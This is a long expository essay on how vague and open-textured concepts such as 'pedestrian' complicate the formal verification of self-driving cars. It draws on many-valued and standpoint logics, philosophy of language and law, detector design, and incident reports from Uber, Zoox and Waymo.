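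Under supervaluational semantics, "some frame is the last cyclist frame" is true, yet there is no particular frame for which "this is the last cyclist frame" is true. Similarly, "the person is a cyclist or is not a cyclist" is true in frame 47, although neither half is. Fine defends this by comparing vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John went to a river bank and did not go to a money bank. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both meanings of "bank", but neither half is true on both. The comparison makes the result intelligible, but no less surprising to someone who expects a true "or" statement to have a true half.

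### A rider on a kick scooter

An adult rides a kick scooter along the edge of the road. Suppose the traffic code recognises only two kinds of unprotected road user, pedestrians and cyclists, and puts everyone in exactly one of them. The code does not settle which one covers scooter riders, but it does contain the rule "yield to pedestrians and cyclists". With p for "the rider is a pedestrian", c for "the rider is a cyclist" and y for "the car yields", the rule is

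G ((p or c) ⇒ y)

A human driver can see at once that the car must yield, without deciding which word fits. Suppose that on a fuzzy scale the rider is a pedestrian to degree 0.6 and a cyclist to degree 0.5. The semantics then give these results:

| Statement | Minimum and maximum | Łukasiewicz | Kleene | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.6 | unknown | neither |
| Cyclist | 0.5 | 0.5 | unknown | neither |
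| Both | 0.5 | 0.1 | unknown | false |
| One or the other | 0.6 | 1 | unknown | true |
| Pedestrian or pedestrian | 0.6 | 1 | unknown | neither |

Taking the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or" makes an impossible combination half true, and it makes the duty to yield no stronger than if the code mentioned only pedestrians. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness describes the same problem for a man on the border between average height and tall. People readily assert that he is "tall or of average height", but taking the maximum makes this only as true as the truer of its two parts.

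With Kleene's tables, the duty to yield is unknown. If the car drives on without yielding, the rule becomes "if unknown then false", which is also unknown, so a program that monitors the car would report no violation.

Supervaluation gives the same answer as the driver. Some sharpenings classify the rider as a pedestrian and the rest as a cyclist, but "the rider is a pedestrian or a cyclist" is true on all of them, so a car that fails to yield breaks the rule.

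Łukasiewicz's "or" also gives the right answer, but only by accident. It makes "pedestrian or pedestrian" completely true as well, although repeating a doubtful claim does not remove the doubt. And if the rider were in a hurry to degree 0.5, it would give 1 for "pedestrian or in a hurry", even though someone can be neither.

Fine has a general argument against all rules that compute the value of a conjunction only from the values of its two parts. Suppose p and c are borderline to the same degree but cannot both be true. Then "p and p" should be exactly as doubtful as p, while "p and c" should be false. Such a rule has the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

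Kit Fine calls a logical relation between borderline statements a penumbral connection. His example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also on the border of being small. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening makes it both. "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false, because some sharpenings make it both and others do not.

A verifier can preserve such connections without any new logic. An engineer adds the condition "exactly one of p and c is true" and leaves open which one. If the car does not yield, it violates the rule either way, so the verifier reports a counterexample. A perception component can easily lose the connection. If a detector scores the rider 0.6 as a pedestrian and 0.5 as a cyclist, and its developers apply a cut-off of 0.7 to each class separately, it reports neither, and the planner receives no detection that would make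 it yield. A cut-off on a score for the combined class could avoid this, but only if someone notices that the rule needs such a class.

### Borderline cases over time

A three-valued temporal logic first needs a different labelling function. *3vLTL* (Belardinelli, Ferrando and Malvone, 2023) uses one that marks each basic statement as true, false or undefined in each state. "Always A" is then true of a run if A is true at every moment, false if A is false at some moment, and undefined otherwise. Suppose that at moment 3, p is undefined and the car is not braking. Then G (p ⇒ b) is false of that run if some other moment contains a definite violation, and undefined otherwise.

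Given a formula and one of the three values, their tool builds an automaton (an abstract machine that reads runs) that accepts exactly the runs that give the formula that value. An engineer can pass the automaton to existing tools to check, for example, whether a design has any run on which the braking requirement is undefined. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, as in ordinary linear temporal logic.

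Bellanger and colleagues add a third truth value, "unknown", to signal temporal logic so that a monitor can report while a system is still running. Suppose P is required to hold throughout the next ten seconds. If P has held for eight seconds, the verdict is unknown, because P could still fail. If P fails after two seconds, the verdict immediately becomes false and stays false. They wrote the operators as small programs in Lustre, a language for control software, and used a model checker to prove that the programs match the definitions. But only the temporal operators can produce "unknown"; a basic statement such as "the rider is a pedestrian" must still be true or false at each moment.

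*Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (Matheu, Damera and colleagues, 2026) allows unknown truth values for both borderline measurements and incomplete runs. Each predicate computes a quantity f and has a margin δ. The predicate is true if f is at least δ, false if f is at most −δ, and unknown in between. If f is the gap to an obstacle minus 2 metres and δ is 0.1 metres, a gap of 2.05 metres makes "the gap is big enough" unknown. A time window that extends past the end of the observed run also introduces an unknown value.

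Planning movements with three-valued logic requires a smooth measure of success instead of three separate verdicts. The verdict becomes a random variable that equals 1 for true, 0 for unknown and −1 for false. Its average is 0 both when the verdict is certain to be unknown and when it has an even chance of being true or false. The average of its square distinguishes these cases, since it is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Half the sum of the two averages is the probability of "true", which is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so an unknown verdict adds nothing to a plan's score.

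In their closed-loop experiment, a simulated robot arm sorted items from a conveyor belt into a bin, and switched to another bin when a person's hand reached into the first. The arm completed the task, although each round of planning took 2.4 to 3.5 seconds and covered a step of only 0.05 seconds. The final value of the safety requirement was "unknown", because the arm had neither violated nor fully satisfied it.

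Standpoint logic lets formulas refer to sets of sharpenings. In Bennett and Gomez Alvarez's account, a standpoint s is a set of sharpenings that fit one point of view. □ₛ A means that A is true on every sharpening in s, and ◇ₛ A means that A is true on at least one. For example, Waymo's labelling rules and those of the *Mixed Signals* dataset could be two standpoints. A rider on an electric kick scooter is definitely a pedestrian from Waymo's standpoint and definitely not one from the *Mixed Signals* standpoint, and a specification can contain both statements without contradiction.

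The logic also covers vagueness in where a thing ends and how many things there are. Bennett and Gomez Alvarez describe two deserts, separated by a slightly moister valley, that some people count as one. Similar cases arise on a street, such as whether an open umbrella that reaches into the braking zone counts as part of the pedestrian holding it.

Their version has no temporal operators, but Gomez Alvarez has also worked with Nicola Gigante and Tim Lyon on a standpoint version of linear temporal logic. An engineer can combine standpoint and temporal operators to state which borderline cases a requirement covers. If □ and ◇ range over all acceptable sharpenings, G (□p ⇒ b) requires braking only for clear pedestrians, while G (◇p ⇒ b) requires it for anyone who is a pedestrian under at least one sharpening.

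### What "unknown" can mean

These logics use one symbol for several different situations:

| Reason for the third value | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no fact of the matter | A scooter rider in full view | A decision about the word |
| Perception is uncertain | A shape 80 metres away in fog | More or better sensor data |
| The future is not yet observed | A ten-second requirement after eight seconds | Waiting |
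| The model leaves out detail | A map cell that is part road and part pavement | A finer model |

For Belardinelli and colleagues, the third truth value represents missing information about the system, including information lost when engineers simplify a model to make it easier to check. They contrast this with runtime monitoring, where the third value keeps a monitor from giving a verdict too early. In the temporal logic that Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini introduced in *RobTL* (2022), "unknown" can also mean that a statistical test has used too few simulated runs to decide.

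The differences matter to a planner, which has to choose between waiting and acting. Slowing down and looking again is sensible if the planner receives "unknown" for the shape in the fog, but achieves nothing if it receives the same value for the scooter rider. A useful interface would therefore report the reason for an "unknown" along with the value.

Kleene's tables ignore logical connections between statements in all four situations, not only in cases of vagueness. Even if the shape in the fog must be either a person or a post, and cannot be both, the tables make "a person or a post" unknown when each half is unknown.

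### Where the numbers and the borders come from

Critics of degrees ask why the scooter rider should be a pedestrian to degree 0.6 and not 0.61. Minimum and maximum partly avoid this question because their results depend only on which degree is larger, whereas the results of Łukasiewicz's rules depend on the actual numbers. Even an order can be hard to justify when a concept has several dimensions. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites paradox, two reddish patches differ in hue and brightness, and it may be impossible to say which is redder. The same problem arises when comparing the scooter rider with a person pushing a bicycle with one foot on the pedal, who moves like a cyclist but stands more like a pedestrian.

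One reply is that the numbers belong to a model and need not be exactly right, just as a polygon with many sides is a good model of a circle. This is reasonable for a controller that brakes harder as the degree rises, since a small error in the degree causes a small error in braking. It is less convincing for a proof that the car yields whenever the degree is at least 0.5, because a small change in the degree can reverse the verdict.

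The borderline region has no sharp border either, a problem philosophers call higher-order vagueness. Kleene's logic replaces one implausible line in the film, between cyclist and pedestrian, with two, because it requires a last frame in which the person is definitely a cyclist and a first frame in which the person definitely is not. Supervaluation has the same problem, since nobody can say exactly which sharpenings are acceptable, and the range from frame 40 to frame 55 was itself a sharp choice.

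In 1975, Fine answered by repeating the construction, with acceptable sets of sharpenings, acceptable sets of those sets, and so on. He also considered treating anything that looks at all like a borderline case as a clear borderline case. Engineers can apply this simpler idea by widening the borderline region. If they start it at frame 30 instead of frame 40, some clear cyclists are treated as doubtful cases, which may do little harm. Fine later abandoned supervaluation and argued that vagueness concerns a whole range of cases rather than any single one.

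### Confidence scores and hidden boundaries

A detector's score for "pedestrian" is also a number between 0 and 1, but it is at best a probability, not a degree of truth. If a detector is well calibrated, about 60 out of 100 objects that it scores at 0.6 are pedestrians. Each of the 100 may be clearly a pedestrian or clearly not one, but seen badly. A degree of truth of 0.6 describes how far the concept applies to a single object, even when everyone sees that object well. As the car gets closer, a good detector's score for a clear case should move towards 0 or 1, but the rider's degree of truth should stay the same.

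Degrees also combine differently from probabilities. If two classes exclude each other, the probability of "both" is 0 and the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. The rider's degrees of 0.6 and 0.5 could not be probabilities of exclusive classes, because they add up to 1.1. Many scores are not good probabilities either, such as the 89% that one detector gave to a pedestrian who did not exist.

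The two numbers can come closer together. Suppose many annotators label each training image, and 60% call the scooter rider a pedestrian while 40% say cyclist. A detector trained on all their answers may learn to output 0.6 for a rider in plain view, and this number reflects disagreement about the word. It still behaves like a probability, since every annotator chose exactly one label. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington has defended degrees of this general kind, which preserve classical logic and do not follow the rules of minimum and maximum. But one cannot tell from a score of 0.6 alone whether it comes from disagreement among annotators or from fog.

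The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that even borderline cases have a truth value. In his view, "cyclist" has an exact boundary, fixed in some complicated way by how people use the word, and nobody can find out where it is. Perhaps the person stops being a cyclist at frame 47. Someone who guessed this would be right only by luck, because knowledge needs a margin for error. We can know that the person is a cyclist in one frame only if the person is also a cyclist in the next.

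This view keeps two-valued logic and explains the scooter case easily: the rider is in fact either a pedestrian or a cyclist, so the car must yield. It also allows probabilities for borderline cases, since those probabilities describe ignorance of a real boundary. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that loose everyday usage could fix a boundary to a thirtieth of a second. Williamson's supporters answer that the alternatives require giving up parts of a logic that works well everywhere else.

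The dispute changes little for an engineer. If the boundary exists but nobody can know where it is, the car has to behave acceptably wherever it might be, which is the same as behaving acceptably on every sharpening.

### Braking if some sharpening says "pedestrian"

Suppose an engineer requires G (p ⇒ b) to be true on every sharpening, which is □G (p ⇒ b). Whether the car is braking is a measurable fact that does not vary from one sharpening to another. If some sharpening makes p true at a moment when the car is not braking, the requirement fails on that sharpening. The car therefore has to brake whenever at least one sharpening makes p true, and doing so is also enough. In symbols,

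□G (p ⇒ b) is equivalent to G (◇p ⇒ b)

An engineer who wants the requirement to be true in Fine's sense, meaning true on every sharpening of "pedestrian", must accept the cautious rule "brake if at least one sharpening counts the object as a pedestrian".

The most visible drawback of the cautious rule is unnecessary braking, which can be dangerous. Suppose two cars with equally good brakes are travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, 15 metres apart. If the car in front brakes hard for a doubtful case and the driver behind needs 1.5 seconds to react, the second car travels about 21 metres before it starts to slow down, and it hits the first. The rule also conflicts with Spanfelner and colleagues' example of a safety goal, that the emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. A milder design would brake hard if the object counts as a pedestrian on every sharpening, and only slow down if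 it does on some but not all. The engineer could then no longer claim that the original requirement is true on every sharpening.

Cautious versions of two rules can also contradict each other. For example, a crossing might require cars to stop for pedestrians but forbid them to stop for cyclists, who have to wait. On every sharpening, the car has one clear duty towards the scooter rider, but the cautious versions require it both to stop and not to stop. This conflict is a practical consequence of a logic that Stanisław Jaśkowski, a student of Łukasiewicz, proposed for vague concepts. It counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one sharpening, so "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian" are both true of the rider, but "pedestrian and not a pedestrian" is not. To resolve the conflict between the rules, someone has to choose a sharpening or rank the rules.

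Courts sometimes set the threshold for a vague term. German law allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), court rulings have set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 kilometres per hour. Esterle and colleagues use the same value for cars because they found no other. An engineer could also leave the threshold open, say between 5 and 20 kilometres per hour, and use a verifier to try to prove a property for every value in that range.

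That works because each sharpening of "substantially higher" is a single number. A sharpening of "pedestrian" over camera images is a set of images, and nobody can write down one that agrees with human judgement. To apply the cautious rule, the car needs at least an outer limit, meaning a condition that every possible pedestrian meets and that a program can check. The 8-foot height limit that Salay and Czarnecki proposed is roughly such a condition, but a car that followed it would also brake needlessly for objects such as postboxes. How often the car brakes needlessly therefore depends less on how vague "pedestrian" is than on how closely engineers can fit a computable outer limit to the set of possible pedestrians.

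### What researchers have tried

Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center have made the most extensive attempt to apply these ideas to traffic rules (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). They give many vague terms two exact versions, a sufficient one that covers only clear cases and a necessary one that also covers doubtful ones. Each rule then has one form that detects when a car definitely satisfies it and another that detects when a car definitely violates it.

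One formalisation of a German traffic rule shows how borderline cases can arise. The rule says that a car must "generally" keep enough distance to stop behind the vehicle ahead, with exceptions that include convoys and traffic that is just starting to move. Traffic surely satisfies the formalised rule if all vehicles outside a convoy keep enough distance. It surely violates the rule if a vehicle outside a convoy follows too closely while travelling faster than 10 metres per second. A car outside a convoy that follows too closely at 5 metres per second therefore gets neither verdict.

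This method is easy to build into existing tools, but it can lose penumbral connections just as Kleene's tables do. The scooter rider is neither clearly a pedestrian nor clearly a cyclist. If an engineer writes the sufficient versions of the two words separately and joins them with "or", a car that fails to yield to the rider does not count as surely violating the rule. To avoid this, the engineer has to define "pedestrian or cyclist" as one term.

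Westhofen and colleagues identified more than 160 German rules relevant to motorway driving and formalised 111 of them, 62% of those completely. This required over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 of the terms could not be completely formalised, and about half of those were vague legal concepts. Westhofen and colleagues distinguish vagueness from uncertainty, calling a term vague if its truth in some case stays unclear even when all the necessary information is available.

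Researchers have tried very little of this on real perception systems. Westhofen and colleagues tested 26 rules, all in simulated traffic. Matheu and colleagues used a simulated robot arm, with predicates about positions, movements and the state of the gripper, not images. The published test of *3vLTL* measures how its running time grows with the length of a formula. No third value or set of sharpenings in these experiments came from a camera or a lidar. About half of the terms in Westhofen and colleagues' traffic rules, including "vehicle", are "observable entities", which their formulas assume the perception system recognises.

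## Open texture: objects and scenes that no definition foresaw

Sharpenings settle only the doubtful cases that someone has thought of, and nobody can list all the new ones that inventions and accidents will produce. Even a concept with no known borderline cases can fail when something new turns up. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this property open texture.

### Waismann's cat

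Waismann first presented the idea in "Verifiability" (1945), according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023). He was attacking the view that a statement is meaningful only if observations could verify it completely. Suppose someone says there is a cat next door, and confirms this by looking at the animal, stroking it and hearing it purr. If it later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying, it might be a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties. The rules for using "cat" don't settle which, because nobody needed a rule for such an animal.

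Scientific definitions have the same weakness. Chemists can identify gold by its spectrum, but Waismann imagined a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. He also imagined a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a hand's span tall. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarises the argument that no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because we cannot imagine them all.

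Open texture differs from vagueness. "Cyclist" is vague because everyone already knows of doubtful cases, such as a person halfway off a bicycle. "Gold" may have no doubtful cases today, but one could still appear tomorrow. Ogleznev, in *The "Open Texture" of Empirical Concepts and Linguistic Anti-Reductionism of Friedrich Waismann*, describes open texture as the possibility of vagueness, and adds that people can remove vagueness but not open texture. An engineer who defines "substantially higher speed" as 10 kilometres per hour has removed the vagueness. Few surprises remain because every speed lies on the same scale, whereas kinds of object do not lie on a scale that anyone can survey in advance.

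*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann does not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Whether a shape in fog is a car is only a question of knowledge, but with a truly new kind of object, we can have all the facts and still have no settled answer to whether the word "car" applies.

A formula over pixels would still return "yes" or "no" for a picture of a new kind of object, but neither answer is correct or incorrect until people decide whether the object is a pedestrian.

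### The rule against vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made open texture a standard topic in law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is less clear. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) explains Hart's view that rules have a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones.

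Bicycles and roller skates were familiar in 1958, so Hart's examples partly reflect ordinary vagueness. In *Closing In on Open Texture*, Thornton warns against stretching Hart's notion to cover everything in Waismann's. Still, a town council that wrote the rule in 1958 could not have had electric scooters in mind.

Hart's critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core was open to doubt. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) gives the example of a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the people who wrote the rule may not have meant to exclude it. A stack of new stop signs on a road crew's lorry is a similar case for a car, because they are real stop signs but are not there to make it stop.

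Hart returned to the subject in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He observed that law works only because most people can recognise particular things and acts as instances of the general classes it mentions. Legislators cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the unforeseen ones. When such a case arises in law, a judge has to choose between the interests at stake, but an automated car has to respond within a few seconds, without a judge.

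### "Pedestrian" in a traffic code

California's vehicle code defines a pedestrian as a person who is on foot, or who is using an "electric personal assistive mobility device" or a human-powered conveyance other than a bicycle. The definition also includes people who use powered wheelchairs because of a disability. The legislature added the clause about electric devices in 2002, shortly after the Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeler, was unveiled.

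The legal definition of a pedestrian is exact for scooter riders but hard to apply by sight. A person pushing a kick scooter with one foot is a pedestrian and a person on an electric scooter is not, although the only visible difference may be a battery under the floorboard. Waymo's labels count both as pedestrians, which is reasonable for predicting who might get hurt, but a verifier that treated these labels as legal categories would apply the wrong rules to electric scooters.

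A delivery robot on the pavement is not a pedestrian in California because it is not a person, but Pennsylvania passed a law in 2020 that classes such robots as pedestrians. Either classification can make sense, depending on its purpose. A robot needs room to cross the road just as a person does, but a car that has to hit one of them should hit the robot.

People in costume fit the legal definition of a pedestrian but can be hard for a detector to recognise. Someone dressed as a dinosaur is a person afoot, and two people inside a pantomime horse are two pedestrians, but the detector may have seen few or no people dressed this way in training.

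Powered shoes are the closest parallel to Waismann's cat. In 2022 an American company introduced a pair with small motor-driven wheels under the soles, which let the wearer move at up to about 11 kilometres per hour while taking ordinary steps. It is unclear whether that person is afoot. Even a careful drafter would have had no reason to settle the question when people walked without motors.

### A classifier with three classes

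A detector with a fixed list of classes faces the same problem in arithmetic form. Suppose the list is pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. The network computes a raw score z for each class, and a standard last step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1:

score for class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

If a classifier gives a delivery robot raw scores of 2 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for vehicle, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives final scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "None of these" gets no score because it is not one of the classes. Raw scores of −3, −4 and −5 would suggest that the robot resembles none of the classes, but they produce the same final scores. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so it discards the information that all three are low.

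Many detectors instead score each class separately, using 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The low raw scores then become 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector reports no object and treats the robot as background, whereas the previous method classified it as probably a pedestrian.

### Noticing that something is not on the list

Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag inputs that are unlike the training data. One method, the energy score, takes the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the raw scores, which keeps the information that softmax discards. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 2.4, while −3, −4 and −5 give −2.6. Developers choose a cut-off using familiar images and treat any input that scores below it as unfamiliar.

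The method works only if unfamiliar things produce low raw scores, which isn't guaranteed. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that detection methods built on an ordinary classifier do not directly test whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that distinguish the two. Likewise, a tall, narrow delivery robot could get a high raw score for "pedestrian" because it has the upright edges that distinguish pedestrians from vehicles. Zhen Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that in some settings no learning method can reliably detect every possible kind of unfamiliar input.

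A second limitation is that an unfamiliar object can still belong to a category on the list. The person in the dinosaur costume should count as a pedestrian, while the robot should not, at least in California. Flagging both as unfamiliar gives the planner a reason to be careful but doesn't identify which one is a pedestrian.

Developers can also add a class for unknown objects, so that the detector can report an object without identifying it. The nuScenes dataset has a class for debris that is too large to drive over safely, which covers objects as different as a branch and a full rubbish bag. Such a class lets the planner react to these objects, but developers must still train the detector on examples and decide how an unidentified object is likely to move.

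Open-vocabulary detectors search for a phrase the user supplies instead of a fixed list of classes. The network converts the phrase and regions of the image into vectors, and reports the regions whose vectors match the phrase's. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, looks for every object that matches a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". Its training data had four million concept labels. Meta reported about twice the accuracy of earlier systems, and 75% to 80% of human performance on its own benchmark of 270,000 concepts. An engineer can now ask for "delivery robot" or "person in a dinosaur costume" without collecting a new training set.

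An open-vocabulary detector prompted with "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "vehicle" still looks only for those three, even if it could have handled many others. A model that can describe scenes in its own words, such as Google's Gemini, avoids this problem, but the planner may then receive a term like "motorised shoes" that appears in none of its rules. Many current systems still use short lists, such as Foundation4D's twelve classes.

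### Proofs over a fixed vocabulary

Let p, c and v mean that a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle is in the braking zone, and let b mean that the car is braking. A verifier might prove

G ((p or c or v) ⇒ b)

Now a delivery robot rolls into the zone, and the car hits it without braking. All three propositions are false, so the car does not violate the requirement. The proof is correct, since the formula places no condition on robots.

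An engineer might try to cover everything by adding o, "some object is in the braking zone", together with the assumption

G (o ⇒ (p or c or v))

From the two formulas, a verifier can derive the seemingly much stronger G (o ⇒ b), that the car brakes for every object. But the robot makes the added assumption false, so the conclusion no longer follows for any street with a robot on it. The verifier searches every run that its model of the environment allows, but it cannot detect this problem because the model contains only the three listed kinds of object.

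### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car's software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
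|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

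The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. People have pushed bicycles across roads for more than a century, so she was a familiar kind of road user in a form that the design had not allowed for.

The wrong labels led the software to mispredict her path. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. When the car was 74 metres from the point of impact, it was travelling at about 20 metres per second. With a half-second delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the software's maximum, it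 could have stopped in about 39 metres.

Classification was only one of the causes. The safety driver was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the collision, and the software was designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The Volvo system also recognised only a short list of object types, including pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, so a system with a fixed list can still prevent collisions when the list covers the common cases.

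The same records describe an earlier incident in which one of Uber's cars struck a bollard that was bent over and partly blocking its lane.

### Smoke, closed lanes and hand signals

On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. Firefighters had not yet put out cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A remote worker guided it out, and nobody was hurt. Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas.

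Zoox recalled all 105 of its vehicles because their software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The company told Bloomberg that the update improved detection of emergency scenes by "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations", according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. That wording suggests that the software had no category for smoke, or at least did not use smoke to recognise emergencies. This is the clearest case here of something familiar to people but new to the machine.

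In an earlier recall, Zoox described rare situations in which a stopped car could lose track of a person lying right beside it and drive off (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, 2025). People are a familiar category, but a person lying on the ground has an unfamiliar form. The sensors may also have had trouble covering an area so close to the car.

Waymo's closed-lane incidents are harder to classify. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo attributed these incidents, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The Phoenix cars did not recognise signs that were there,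 which looks like missed detection. Some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the closure and made a bad decision, which a better vocabulary would not fix.

In one of the November incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were running a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a rolling roadblock, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). There are no cones or signs, and the closed stretch of road moves with the police car, so a definition of "closed lane" that listed cones, barriers and signs would miss it. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California but slowed down on first seeing it.

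Waymo's other November recall concerned intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a case in which a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The car had evidently recognised the officer, but it also needed a rule for whether a command remains in force when the person who gave it is out of sight.

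People knew how to classify everything involved in these events. The events show that the vocabularies and rules of current cars are narrower than those of ordinary drivers, which is a more modest point than Waismann's. The sample is also selective, because companies file recalls for failures and not for the many odd scenes that their cars handle well. But the failures matter to the authorities. A week before the Zoox recall, the top US car-safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

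### Restricting where the car drives

One response is to keep the car away from places where surprises are likely. Engineers call the permitted conditions the operational design domain. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, and not in heavy rain or snow. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company stopped freeway trips throughout the country, which prevents its cars from entering closed freeway lanes.

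Such limits work best when they mention only places and times. A car can use a map to determine that it is on a freeway, and Waymo's June changes included better information about planned construction. But accidents and rolling roadblocks are not scheduled in advance. To follow a limit such as "do not drive near an active fire scene", the car must first recognise the scene or be told about it. The Tempe crash also shows that unforeseen situations can still occur on a restricted route, even one that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times.

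### Default rules for unknown objects

Another response is to decide in advance how to treat anything the car cannot classify. Uber's software had such a rule, but it was a bad one because it assumed that an unknown object stays where it is. Suppose it had instead assumed that an unknown object may move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. The software first classified the woman as "other" 5.2 seconds before the impact, so under this rule she could have covered 15.6 metres by the time the car arrived. The carriageway there is 15.5 metres wide, so the car would have had to allow for her wherever she stood on it.

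The same rule would make the car take precautions around every unidentified bin and cardboard box within about 15 metres of its path. Uber was worried enough about false alarms to have the software wait one second before reacting to an emergency. Some of these precautions can be avoided by using an object's observed movement instead of the worst-case assumption. Uber's software has allowed this since the crash by keeping an object's history when its classification changes.

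Requirements that ignore what kind of object is present take this approach furthest. They would have helped in Tempe, where there was something solid to avoid, but they help little with a closed lane, which may be empty until the workers arrive, or with an officer's raised hand, whose meaning does not depend on its size or position.

### Revising the vocabulary

Companies can also add to the list after each incident, as California's legislature did for the Segway. Zoox updated its whole fleet 25 days after the fire, faster than a whole population of human drivers could learn a new rule. This method suits open texture because it does not depend on the list ever being complete.

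Revision requires an incident first, and it may not work. Waymo had finished installing its construction-zone update by 29 June, but eight of its cars entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that the company updated the software again on 6 November, and that days later three more cars drove into freeway lanes that cones marked as closed. A similar problem occurred with school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a remedy for cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again too early. Claims Journal reports that regulators are now examining whether the remedy failed, since most of the known violations came after it.

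Adding a word had not been enough, since "closed lane" and "stopped school bus" were already in the vocabulary by then. An engineer can add a new proposition such as "heavy smoke ahead", and a verifier can then prove that the car stops whenever that proposition is true. But the perception system determines whether the proposition is true when there is smoke on the road.

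## How a verifier's symbols get their meaning from a perception system

If an engineer renames "heavy smoke ahead" to "x17" throughout a specification, the verifier produces the same proof, because it applies rules to the shapes of symbols and doesn't use their meanings. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how symbols handled this way could mean anything except to the people who interpret them.

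### The dictionary and the zebra

Harnad, a cognitive scientist, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The entry for "zebra" leads to the characters for "horse" and "stripes", whose entries lead to more characters, and the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. The attempt to define a pedestrian by legs and arms led to a similar regress. Some defenders of symbolic AI replied that one only has to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad thought they badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the right objects.

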